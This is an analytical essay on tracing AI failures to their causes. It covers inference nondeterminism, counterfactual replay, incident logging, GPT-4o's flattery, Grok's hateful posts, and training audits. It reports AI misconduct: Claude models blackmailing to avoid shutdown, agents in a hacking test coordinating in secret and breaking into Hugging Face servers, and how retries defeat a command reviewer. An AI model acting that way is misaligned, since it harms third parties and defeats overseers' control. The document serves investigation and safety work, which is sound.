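Most companies use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a tiny sample, and the provider had not guaranteed that it would use the seed. However, larger experiments support the result.

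Those experiments mostly set the temperature to zero, the least random setting. The model should then always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), but in practice the output still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

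The differences begin because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it starts with 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions, so the model's reply can depend on how busy the server was. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

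The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring repeatable output could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may explain why providers rarely use these methods outside debugging and verification.

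Turning on repeatable calculations after a failure doesn't recover the original run, which took place on the faster system. An investigator who accepts the slower speed only gets new runs that match one another, as the five restored copies did.

Reusing earlier calculations can also make runs differ. An agent sends its whole growing transcript to the model at every step, so servers save time by storing, or caching, their calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-turn agent tasks, sending one request at a time so that batches could not interfere. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, runs that used cached calculations differed from runs that recomputed everything in 37.4% of tasks. They differed in 82.5% of tasks with a compressed version that stores the model's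 weights in four bits instead of 16.

As with the missing position in the random sequence, the cause was missing state, in this case the contents of the cache. When the researchers restored those contents, each kind of run repeated exactly. The contents depend on earlier requests, so someone who saved only the current request could not reproduce the reply. The server's command for erasing the cache also reported success but left the contents in place.

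Some newer models no longer offer a temperature of zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) found that two GPT-6 models and two Claude 5.5 models rejected the setting, while Google's Gemini models accepted it but ignored it. The paper also notes that five identical replies rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run, because a reply that changes 45% of the time will still stay the same five times in a row about 5% of the time.

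The variation is harmless for many purposes. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the same program at temperature zero, and all of them were correct. In the cache experiments, some answers to school maths problems changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy. An engineer who wants only failure rates may therefore get good estimates from a system whose runs never repeat exactly.

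A system that repeats a run exactly can still diverge after a small change to its input. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) tested committees of five AI agents that discussed a scenario for 20 rounds, on a system where exact repeats gave identical results. Small changes of wording that kept the meaning still made the discussions diverge and could alter the final decision. When an engineer edits an agent's instructions, some of the effect may therefore come from the wording alone. A placebo edit, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning, would help the engineer estimate how much.

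The provider may also have changed the model since the failure. It can train the model further, compress it or alter its standing instructions without changing its name. Outsiders mostly do not monitor such updates because existing tests cost too much to run regularly, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a cheaper test that requests a single token many times and compares the average probabilities the model assigns. The test can detect a change as small as one step of extra training, but it works only where the provider reveals those probabilities. An investigator could use it to check whether the model has changed since an incident, but only if someone had run the test before the incident.

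### Reusing the same luck

Suppose the engineer runs the model on her own machine and has solved all these problems, so she can repeat the failed run exactly. If she then changes one sentence in the instructions, the probabilities of the model's next token change, and she has to decide how to apply the random draws from the original run to the new probabilities.

A widely used answer is the Gumbel-max method. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced it for counterfactual questions such as whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. The computer draws a random number for each option from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. It adds each number to the natural logarithm of that option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. This selects each option with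 exactly its original probability. To answer the counterfactual question, we keep the random numbers and replace the probabilities.

For example, a model might be about to write one of two tokens, "delete" or "ask". Under the old instructions, the probabilities are 60% for "delete" and 40% for "ask". Under the new ones, they are 30% and 70%. The random numbers in the failed run were 0.90 for "delete" and 0.50 for "ask".

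| | Total for "delete" | Total for "ask" | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | ln 0.6 + 0.90 = 0.39 | ln 0.4 + 0.50 = −0.42 | "delete" |
| New instructions | ln 0.3 + 0.90 = −0.30 | ln 0.7 + 0.50 = 0.14 | "ask" |

With these random numbers, the new instructions would have prevented the deletion. If the random number for "delete" had been 1.60 instead, its total under the new instructions would have been 0.40, and the model would have deleted the database anyway.

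If nobody saved the random numbers, we can still work out which ones are compatible with the deletion. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does this for whole texts. In the two-token case, any random numbers that lead to "delete" under the new instructions also lead to "delete" under the old ones. Of every 100 runs, 60 delete under the old instructions and 30 of those still delete under the new ones, so the probability of necessity is 50%. A re-run with new random numbers would suggest 70%.

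With two options, the method always gives the lowest value that the two failure rates allow. This follows from a property Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can change to another option only if that option has become more probable relative to the one that occurred. If the new instructions had raised the probability of "delete" from 60% to 70%, the method would have given a 100% probability that the model would still have deleted the database.

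*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two small open models. The program saves the state of the random number generator before each token, which takes very little memory. In one test, a model had written a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for an island and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and let the model continue. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. With the original random numbers, it stayed the same for longer, but the ending still changed, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 altered texts, reusing the random numbers kept the new version closer to the original on average.

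### An assumption about luck

A text that stays close to the original looks like a better counterfactual, but no experiment can confirm that it is one. Another method might fit all the observed probabilities equally well and give a different answer. Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this with four possible outcomes, which we can turn into four actions by an agent that deleted a database:

| Action | Old instructions | New instructions |
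|---|---|---|
| Archive | 25% | 0% |
| Delete | 25% | 25% |
| Rename | 30% | 25% |
| Ask | 20% | 50% |

A simpler method than Gumbel-max draws one random number between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities down the list of actions, and picks the action at which the sum first exceeds the number. Since the agent deleted the database, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the new instructions, any such number leads to "rename". If we swap the last two actions in the list, the same number leads to "ask" instead. With Gumbel-max, the agent would have deleted the database again with a probability of about 77% and would otherwise have asked.

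All three procedures reproduce both columns of the table exactly, but the first two imply that the new instructions would certainly have prevented the deletion, while the third implies that they probably would not have. Oberst and Sontag consider "rename" an unintuitive answer because the new instructions made renaming less likely. That is a reasonable argument for their method, but it relies on an intuition about causes that data cannot confirm or refute.

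With software, unlike with patients, we can look up which method the program used. If the provider's program chose tokens by going down a list, we could give it the same random number and see which token it picks. The answer is definite for that program, but it can depend on the arbitrary order of the list. It would be odd for a court to find a company liable under one order and not another when both versions of the product behave identically in every test. An investigator who reports this kind of counterfactual should name the method and, if possible, show whether another reasonable method changes the answer.

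*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max method always makes the token that actually occurred more likely in the counterfactual. When that token was part of the failure, this biases the result towards the conclusion that the failure would have happened anyway.

Reusing the original run's random numbers is harder in long runs because the program matches them to the new text by position. If the new version of a sentence is one token longer, each later number applies to a different word than before. An extra tool call likewise shifts the random numbers for every call after it. Developers can reduce this problem by giving each tool its own random sequence, but once the agent pursues a different plan, there is no natural way to match the original numbers to the new steps. Shah considered reusing the same random numbers in Causal Agent Replay but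 left it for later because the texts diverge too much.

Careful treatment of luck also doesn't help if the model of the surroundings is wrong. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, using a model of the disease that left out blood sugar. In about 10% of the cases, the patient had died and the method concluded that a new treatment policy would probably have saved them. The new policy was actually worse than the old one, partly because it stopped treating patients whose blood sugar was dangerously low. The researchers built in this flaw to show that doctors could find it by looking at individual cases. Such counterfactuals are useful for finding flaws even when they shouldn't be taken as conclusions about what would have happened.

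### What to record before a failure

How much of the original run an investigator can reproduce depends on what the developer recorded before the failure. Software engineers use a technique called record and replay. While a program runs, they record everything it could not compute itself, such as the time, network replies and random numbers. They can then rerun it with the recorded values and get the same behaviour.

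Shah applies the technique to agents by treating each reply from the model as one of those recorded values. The engineer can then repeat the failed run up to the step she wants to change without calling the model, so it doesn't matter that the model would reply differently today. She needs the model only for the steps after the change.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for what developers should keep. It recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning and the software around it. It also recommends recording the model's exact version, temperature and seeds, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after the agent used it. For serious incidents, it recommends that investigators be able to run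 the same version of the model in the same environment, under secure conditions if necessary.

The snapshot and cache experiments suggest some additions to that list:

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| All inputs and outputs, in order and with times | An exact repeat up to the step that the investigator changes |
| Files, databases and tool states at each step | A restart in the surroundings the agent actually faced |
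| The exact model, kept available | Failure rates with and without the change |
| The position in every random sequence, as well as the seed | The same luck after the restart |
| The server's cache contents and batch sizes | An exact repeat of the model's own calculations |

Only the provider can supply the last of these, and saving it for every request would probably cost too much, so investigators will usually have to settle for failure rates when the model is hosted. The other items are more realistic to save because random positions take up almost no space, and a developer can save the surroundings only before risky actions such as deletions instead of at every step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) notes that a seed cannot keep external content such as a web page from changing, so the developer has to save it as the agent saw it.

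Developers also need to test their recordings. They could regularly pick a few ordinary runs, restore each from the middle and compare the result with the original. For a hosted model, the test should send the recorded inputs one call at a time. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran whole episodes, the new runs soon diverged from the originals, and 52 of 56 calls no longer had a counterpart.

Complete logs contain private conversations, passwords and business secrets, so companies have good reasons to delete them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar default, with longer storage once an investigation begins or when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. Thirty days is enough when somebody notices the damage at once, as with a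 deleted database, but too short for harm that takes months to come to light. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, so nobody will be able to restore a failed run unless those customers keep their own logs.

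## GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's July 2025 posts: tracing a failure to training or instructions

Restoring a saved run helps when one agent has made one bad decision. It is less useful when a chatbot starts misbehaving in thousands of conversations at once, which usually means its developer has changed something. In April 2025, GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, began to flatter its users after an update to its training. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler after an update to its instructions. Each company reversed its update and named a cause. xAI could test its explanation in hours, but a full test of OpenAI's would have required retraining the model many times.

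### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the GPT-4o update. For such updates, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT.

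OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
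|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours honesty when either new signal is added alone, but favours flattery when both are added. An engineer who tested the signals separately would approve both, and after the failure she would find that removing either one fixes the problem.

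OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users' ratings. Those ratings were a poor check on this update because they measured much the same thing as the new reward.

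### What the rollback proved

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

Rolling back a model update reverses all of its changes at once. If GPT-4o's flattery disappears after the rollback, something in the update was necessary for it, but the rollback can't show whether that was the training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, another change, or a combination.

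In this case the instructions changed as well. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's instructions during the update and again after the rollback, and had found differences that could have caused the flattery. Those differences may simply be OpenAI's Sunday repair, in which case they reveal how the company treated the problem and not what started it. But they do mean that a comparison of the model before and after the rollback mixes two changes. To separate them, OpenAI would need all four combinations of model and instructions:

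| | Original instructions | Edited instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier model** | Before 24 April | After the rollback |
| **April model** | 25 to 27 April | During the rollback |

The dates show when users would have used each combination of model and instructions, assuming the update did not change the instructions and OpenAI kept its Sunday edit. OpenAI could also have sent the same few thousand questions to all four combinations in an afternoon. It has not published such a comparison or said how much effect the Sunday edit had.

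OpenAI probably had better evidence about the bundle, too. Before release, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. If it assigned users at random and kept the conversations, it could have scored the replies for flattery afterwards and compared the two models' failure rates under the same conditions. OpenAI also says it tests many adjustments independently before combining them. If it still had the models from those tests, it could have checked them for flattery without training anything new. If each of them showed little flattery and the combined model showed a lot, that would be good evidence for OpenAI's explanation.

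Developers can also learn more by undoing overlapping changes separately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in spring 2026. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and later introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. In April, it added an instruction to be brief. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic reversed the changes on 7, 10 and 20 April. These dates were so close together that Anthropic could hardly have told from user complaints alone which reversal fixed which problem, but it had also found the bug in the code and tested the instruction directly.

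### Removing Grok's instructions line by line

Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on X. On 8 July 2025 it wrote antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update from the night before, which had accidentally added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was using. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three lines in Grok's instructions responsible: that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should understand the tone, context and language of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with whatever the thread already contained, including hate speech.

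An ablation of this kind is simple to run:

1. Collect threads in which Grok wrote hateful replies, along with some ordinary threads.
2. Generate many new replies to each thread with the full instructions, and count the hateful ones.
3. Delete one line, generate the same number of replies and count again.
4. Put the line back and delete the next one.

Instructions are the easiest part of a design to test, because deleting a line doesn't change the model itself and engineers can generate thousands of replies in an hour. Engineers also need a control run with the unedited instructions, because Grok would probably do somewhat better on the bad threads the second time even if nobody changed a word.

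xAI did not publish the threads it used, how many replies it generated, or how often they were hateful with and without each line. It also didn't say whether it had removed the lines one at a time or together, which could change the conclusion. Suppose the second and third lines each gave Grok enough reason to imitate the thread. The results might then look like this (the figures are invented):

| Line removed | Hateful replies |
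|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "Not afraid to offend" | 4% |
| "Understand the tone" | 19% |
| "Reply like a human" | 18% |
| "Understand the tone" and "reply like a human" | 3% |

Removing lines one at a time would identify only the first line as a cause. This is another case of overdetermination, which engineers can detect only by removing lines in groups. Ten lines have 1,024 possible combinations, so in practice engineers would test pairs of lines with similar instructions.

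Another instruction complicates xAI's account. According to The Decoder's summary of *New York Times* tests, xAI had told Grok by 6 July to give "politically incorrect" answers. If that instruction was still active on 8 July, removing it might also have prevented the posts. Both it and xAI's three lines could pass the but-for test, but xAI did not report testing the "politically incorrect" instruction.

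An ablation can also miss the cause of a failure if its test doesn't measure the behavior that went wrong. Anthropic saw no harm in several weeks of internal testing before it added an instruction limiting its coding agent to 25 words between actions. After complaints, the company removed lines from the agent's instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Similarly, if xAI had scored Grok's replies only for accuracy or length, it could have deleted the lines that caused the posts and seen no difference.

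### Would another model have obeyed?

Even a perfect ablation would not rule out Grok's training as a cause. Many people could follow an instruction to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence without praising Hitler, and another model might too. The instructions and the training can both be necessary causes, like the software and the driver in the Tempe crash.

Researchers could test this by giving the same instructions and threads to several other models. If all of them wrote hateful replies, the instructions would be dangerous for almost any model. If only Grok did, something about Grok mattered as well. The comparison could not identify what that was, because the models differ in so many ways.

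In the *New York Times* tests, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, especially those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. The instructions therefore had a large effect, but apparently could not fully override what the model had learned. xAI has acknowledged a similar limit. When Grok 4 kept consulting Musk's opinions on controversial subjects, the company updated its instructions but also said that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

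### Training the model again

To find out whether GPT-4o would have flattered its users without the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to retrain it without that signal and count the flattering replies. Because each choice about how to retrain produces a different model, OpenAI would first have to decide whether to shift the missing weight to the other signals or keep their old weights, and whether to train for the same number of steps or until the model reached the same quality.

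Training the same design twice produces two different models. The order of the examples is usually random, and tiny rounding differences in the chips can add up. Reinforcement learning widens these differences because the model learns from its own answers. If an early answer happens to include a compliment and gets a high score, the model will write more compliments and earn more high scores.

Suppose that removing a component lowers the rate of flattering replies by 3 percentage points, from 12% to 9%, and that repeated trainings of one design vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If engineers train each version n times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

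3 × √(2/n) percentage points

For a 3-point difference to equal two standard errors, √(2/n) has to be one half, so n is 8 trainings of each version, or 16 in total. Even then, the engineers would miss a real 3-point effect about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to be below 3 points as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, they would need about 16 trainings of each version.

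If engineers train each version only once, there is a 24% chance that the version with the harmful component will look better than the one without it. Asking each model more questions doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise failure rate for those two models, and the engineers want to compare the two designs.

Engineers who suspect several components can save runs by testing them together. Three components can be combined in eight ways, and training each combination twice takes 16 runs. Each component is then present in eight models and absent from eight, which is enough to test all three at the precision calculated above. But OpenAI suspected a combination of changes. To show that the thumbs signal does more harm when the memory change is also present, engineers have to compare the signal's effect with and without the memory change, and each effect is estimated from four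 models against four. This doubles the standard error, so matching the original precision takes 64 runs.

All this would yield only two failure rates. If these were 12% and 9%, the probability of necessity for a person harmed by one flattering reply could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

### Two attempts with Claude

Developers sometimes retrain models to explain a failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models would blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. It considers three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Other training, such as training for general capabilities, might have taught habits that carried over badly. Or the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had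 learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Their experiments mostly used small and mid-sized Claude models, which are cheaper to train. When they added documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also trained models on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas, and those models misbehaved about 1% of the time across three kinds of test scenario. The researchers then removed steps from the process that had produced those conversations and trained again. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its principles, the rate rose to 19%. Without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, it rose to 2%, which was within the error bars. If results vary by a few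 points between training runs, chance could easily explain the rise to 2% but is unlikely to explain the rise to 19%.

This is good evidence that different training would have made blackmail rarer, which an engineer choosing a repair needs to know, but it is weaker evidence about what originally went wrong. As with DoVer's corrections, the repair could have worked even if the diagnosis was wrong, since enough good examples might have suppressed a habit that a faulty reward had taught. Kutasov and colleagues argue against the two rival explanations by showing that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that experiment used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, chosen because they were the most likely to improve behaviour, so it can't show whether capability training was making behaviour worse. The researchers say that when they suspect a particular training exercise, they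 normally run a more direct test by training with it and without it.

Anthropic came closer to that test in September 2026, while investigating Claude Mythos 5, which, during a security exercise, had explained away strong evidence that it was attacking real computers. The company had trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible within the rules. Training for the second left out those exercises and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable.

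A difference within the usual variation means the test could not distinguish the versions, which is easily mistaken for evidence that they are equally safe. The versions also differed in two ways, so even a clear result would not have shown that the missing exercises were the cause.

Anthropic later went back to a copy saved halfway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider set of such exercises. It scored the models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best:

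| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Saved copy, halfway through | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Trained from the same copy with more of the exercises | 2.8 |

Starting both trainings from one saved copy halves the work and removes any variation from the first half. But Anthropic reported only one training of each kind, so some of the 1.3-point difference could be luck. It also added a broader set of exercises than the one it had originally left out, so the result does not show how Mythos 5 would have turned out with the early set. Anthropic appropriately says only that leaving the exercises out "likely did contribute", and that it found no definitive root cause.

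### Following the goblins to a reward

Because retraining is so expensive, developers often stop investigating once they find a training signal that could explain a behaviour. In the best-documented example, a harmless one, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

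The first clue was that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. This association alone would not implicate training, because Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, and people who choose such a personality may ask about fantasy games more often.

OpenAI then examined answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, if a share p of answers has some trait, and those answers score d higher on average than the rest, then one training step of size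 η changes the share by

η × d × p × (1 − p)

If η × d is 0.01, a rare word becomes about 1% more common with each step, and after 500 steps it is more than 100 times as common. The audit established the direction of the reward's preference, but OpenAI did not publish its size, so readers can't check whether it was big enough to produce this kind of increase.

It is also unclear which feature of the answers raised the reward. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, which takes little compute because it needs no training.

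The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI therefore tracked the word through training with and without the instructions, and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. It concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the instructions to answers given without them. That is plausible, especially as OpenAI also found many goblins in the example answers used to train a later model, GPT-5.5, which an earlier model had apparently written. But the two rates could also have risen together because of a common cause, such as another reward that favored the word.

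Later events don't settle the matter. Mentions of goblins became rarer when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this removed the personality's instructions without changing the model's training. GPT-5.5 never had the personality and used the words more than its predecessor, which fits the idea that the habit had spread through training. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes. OpenAI did not report training an otherwise identical model without the reward. Because it changed both the reward and the data, a later model that didn't mention goblins would not show which change had worked.

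Other researchers are trying to make this kind of audit more precise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If such measurements prove reliable, a developer could rank a dozen suspect rewards and retrain only to test the top two or three.

### Estimating the effect of training data

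When the suspect is a piece of training data, influence functions offer an estimate without retraining. They are a tool from statistics that predicts how a trained model would change if one example had been missing. Call the model's adjustable numbers its parameters. For a model trained on n examples, the predicted change in the parameters is

H⁻¹g / n

Here g (the gradient) measures how the model's error on that example changes as the parameters change. H (the Hessian) measures the curvature of the average error over all the examples, which is roughly how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. A further calculation converts the change in the parameters into a change in the probability of a particular reply.

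Suppose a model has one parameter, the average of 100 training numbers, and that this average is 50 and one of the numbers is 149. With the usual squared error, g is 50 − 149 = −99 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 149 would lower the average by 0.99, to 49.01. The actual average would be 49.00.

If we remove 50 numbers whose average is 60, the other 50 must average 40, so the true change in the average is −10. Adding up the 50 separate predictions gives −5, half the true change, because the formula assumes that only a small part of the data is removed.

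For a language model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training settled at a point where no small change to the parameters would lower the error, and that retraining would end near the same point. Neither is a safe assumption for a large network.

Another shortcut skips H and checks whether a training example and the faulty reply push the parameters in similar directions. A different method trains many small models on random parts of the data and uses statistics to find which parts correlate with the behaviour. This method involves real retraining, but its results apply to a large model only if the small ones learn in the same way.

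Developers can check any of these estimates by removing the examples it ranks highest and training the model again. For comparison, they also need to train with the same number of examples removed at random, and to repeat both enough times to distinguish the effect of the removal from ordinary variation between training runs. This check takes about as much computing as the experiment the method was supposed to replace. But a developer who has done it once on a smaller model can then use the method more confidently to list examples that may have caused a failure.

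These methods suit questions such as which documents taught a model a false claim. They are a poor fit for the GPT-4o update because the main suspected cause was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Without that reward, the model would have written different answers during training and learned from those. A calculation based on the answers it actually wrote leaves out this effect.

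A copy of the model saved just before the last stage of training shows directly how the model behaved without that stage, so investigators who have one don't need to estimate it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) used this method to check a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that reinforcement learning had made a model more inclined to please whatever was grading it. The test used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Vigji gave both copies the same extra training about what their grader wanted and what others wanted, and the effect did not appear. That doesn't refute the original finding, which concerned a different model with different training. Anyone can repeat the comparison because the copies are public, but outsiders can't do the same for the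 April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI never released for download.

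## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: which claims of prevention were tested

OpenAI never released the model behind its July 2026 security incident. Soon after learning what the model had done, the company shut it down and restricted access to it. OpenAI then published a technical report with several claims about what would have prevented the incident. It had tested some of these claims and only argued for others.

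The incident began during a test on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied private data and code. Most were looking for clues about ExploitGym's automatic scorer, which they expected to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. About 95% of the agents ran on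 an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

| OpenAI's claim | Its evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Production instructions and harness make such attacks far rarer | New experiments on a model it does not name | A lower failure rate for that model |
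| Automatic review would have flagged most dangerous actions | A check of saved transcripts | Detection |
| Earlier warnings could have triggered an earlier response | Hindsight | Depends on the response |
| Impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat | A count of the tasks they discussed | An association |
| Training had rewarded similar behaviour | Examples, and trends during training | A plausible contribution |

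### Production instructions

OpenAI runs its commercial models in a harness designed for customers and instructs them to stay within bounds and avoid harm. The ExploitGym agents had neither the harness nor the instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It found that the production harness and instructions could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

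This is an intervention, so it is the best kind of evidence in OpenAI's report. If the failure rate really falls a hundredfold, then by the formula for the probability of necessity, the production setup would have prevented at least 99% of the individual agents' attacks.

But that figure applies to the July incident only if OpenAI tested the model that caused it, and OpenAI does not say which model it tested. The company had shut down the research model's runs by 23 July and stopped all use of it on 25 July. When Wijk and colleagues began their investigation on 29 July, they could not query the model, and OpenAI told them its researchers couldn't either. The experiments therefore probably used another model, perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol. A model trained to persist might be much harder to restrain with instructions.

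OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not report the underlying rates or the number of runs. It also changed the instructions and the harness together, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Testing each separately would take little effort and would help other developers, who can copy a paragraph of instructions more easily than a whole harness.

A lower breakout rate for single agents may also be less effective than it seems at preventing an incident that involved hundreds of agents. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and each had a 1% chance of breaking out on its own, about 200 would do so. A hundredfold reduction would leave two on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. In July, a single agent set up the main message board, and within six hours 76 agents had written on it. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack soon joined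 in. Production instructions might have kept most of them from joining, but OpenAI does not say whether the agents in its experiments could read messages from other agents.

OpenAI adds that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is probably true, but those filters would have stopped the test, which was meant to measure what the models could do without them. They would have prevented the intrusion only in the sense that cancelling the test would have. A more useful question is which safeguards would have let OpenAI run the test safely.

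### Flagging an action and stopping it

OpenAI also offers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

This is an open-loop replay. It is good evidence of detection because the reviewer judged the agents' real commands, but it can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Suppose the reviewer stops 90% of dangerous commands and judges each one independently. An agent that gives up after its first refusal has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous command through. An agent that tries ten different dangerous commands has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, even though the reviewer's detection rate is the same.

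Anthropic went further with its own incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. It first checked how many of the models' actions its reviewer, auto mode, would have denied, then resumed a limited number of runs from the point of a denial.

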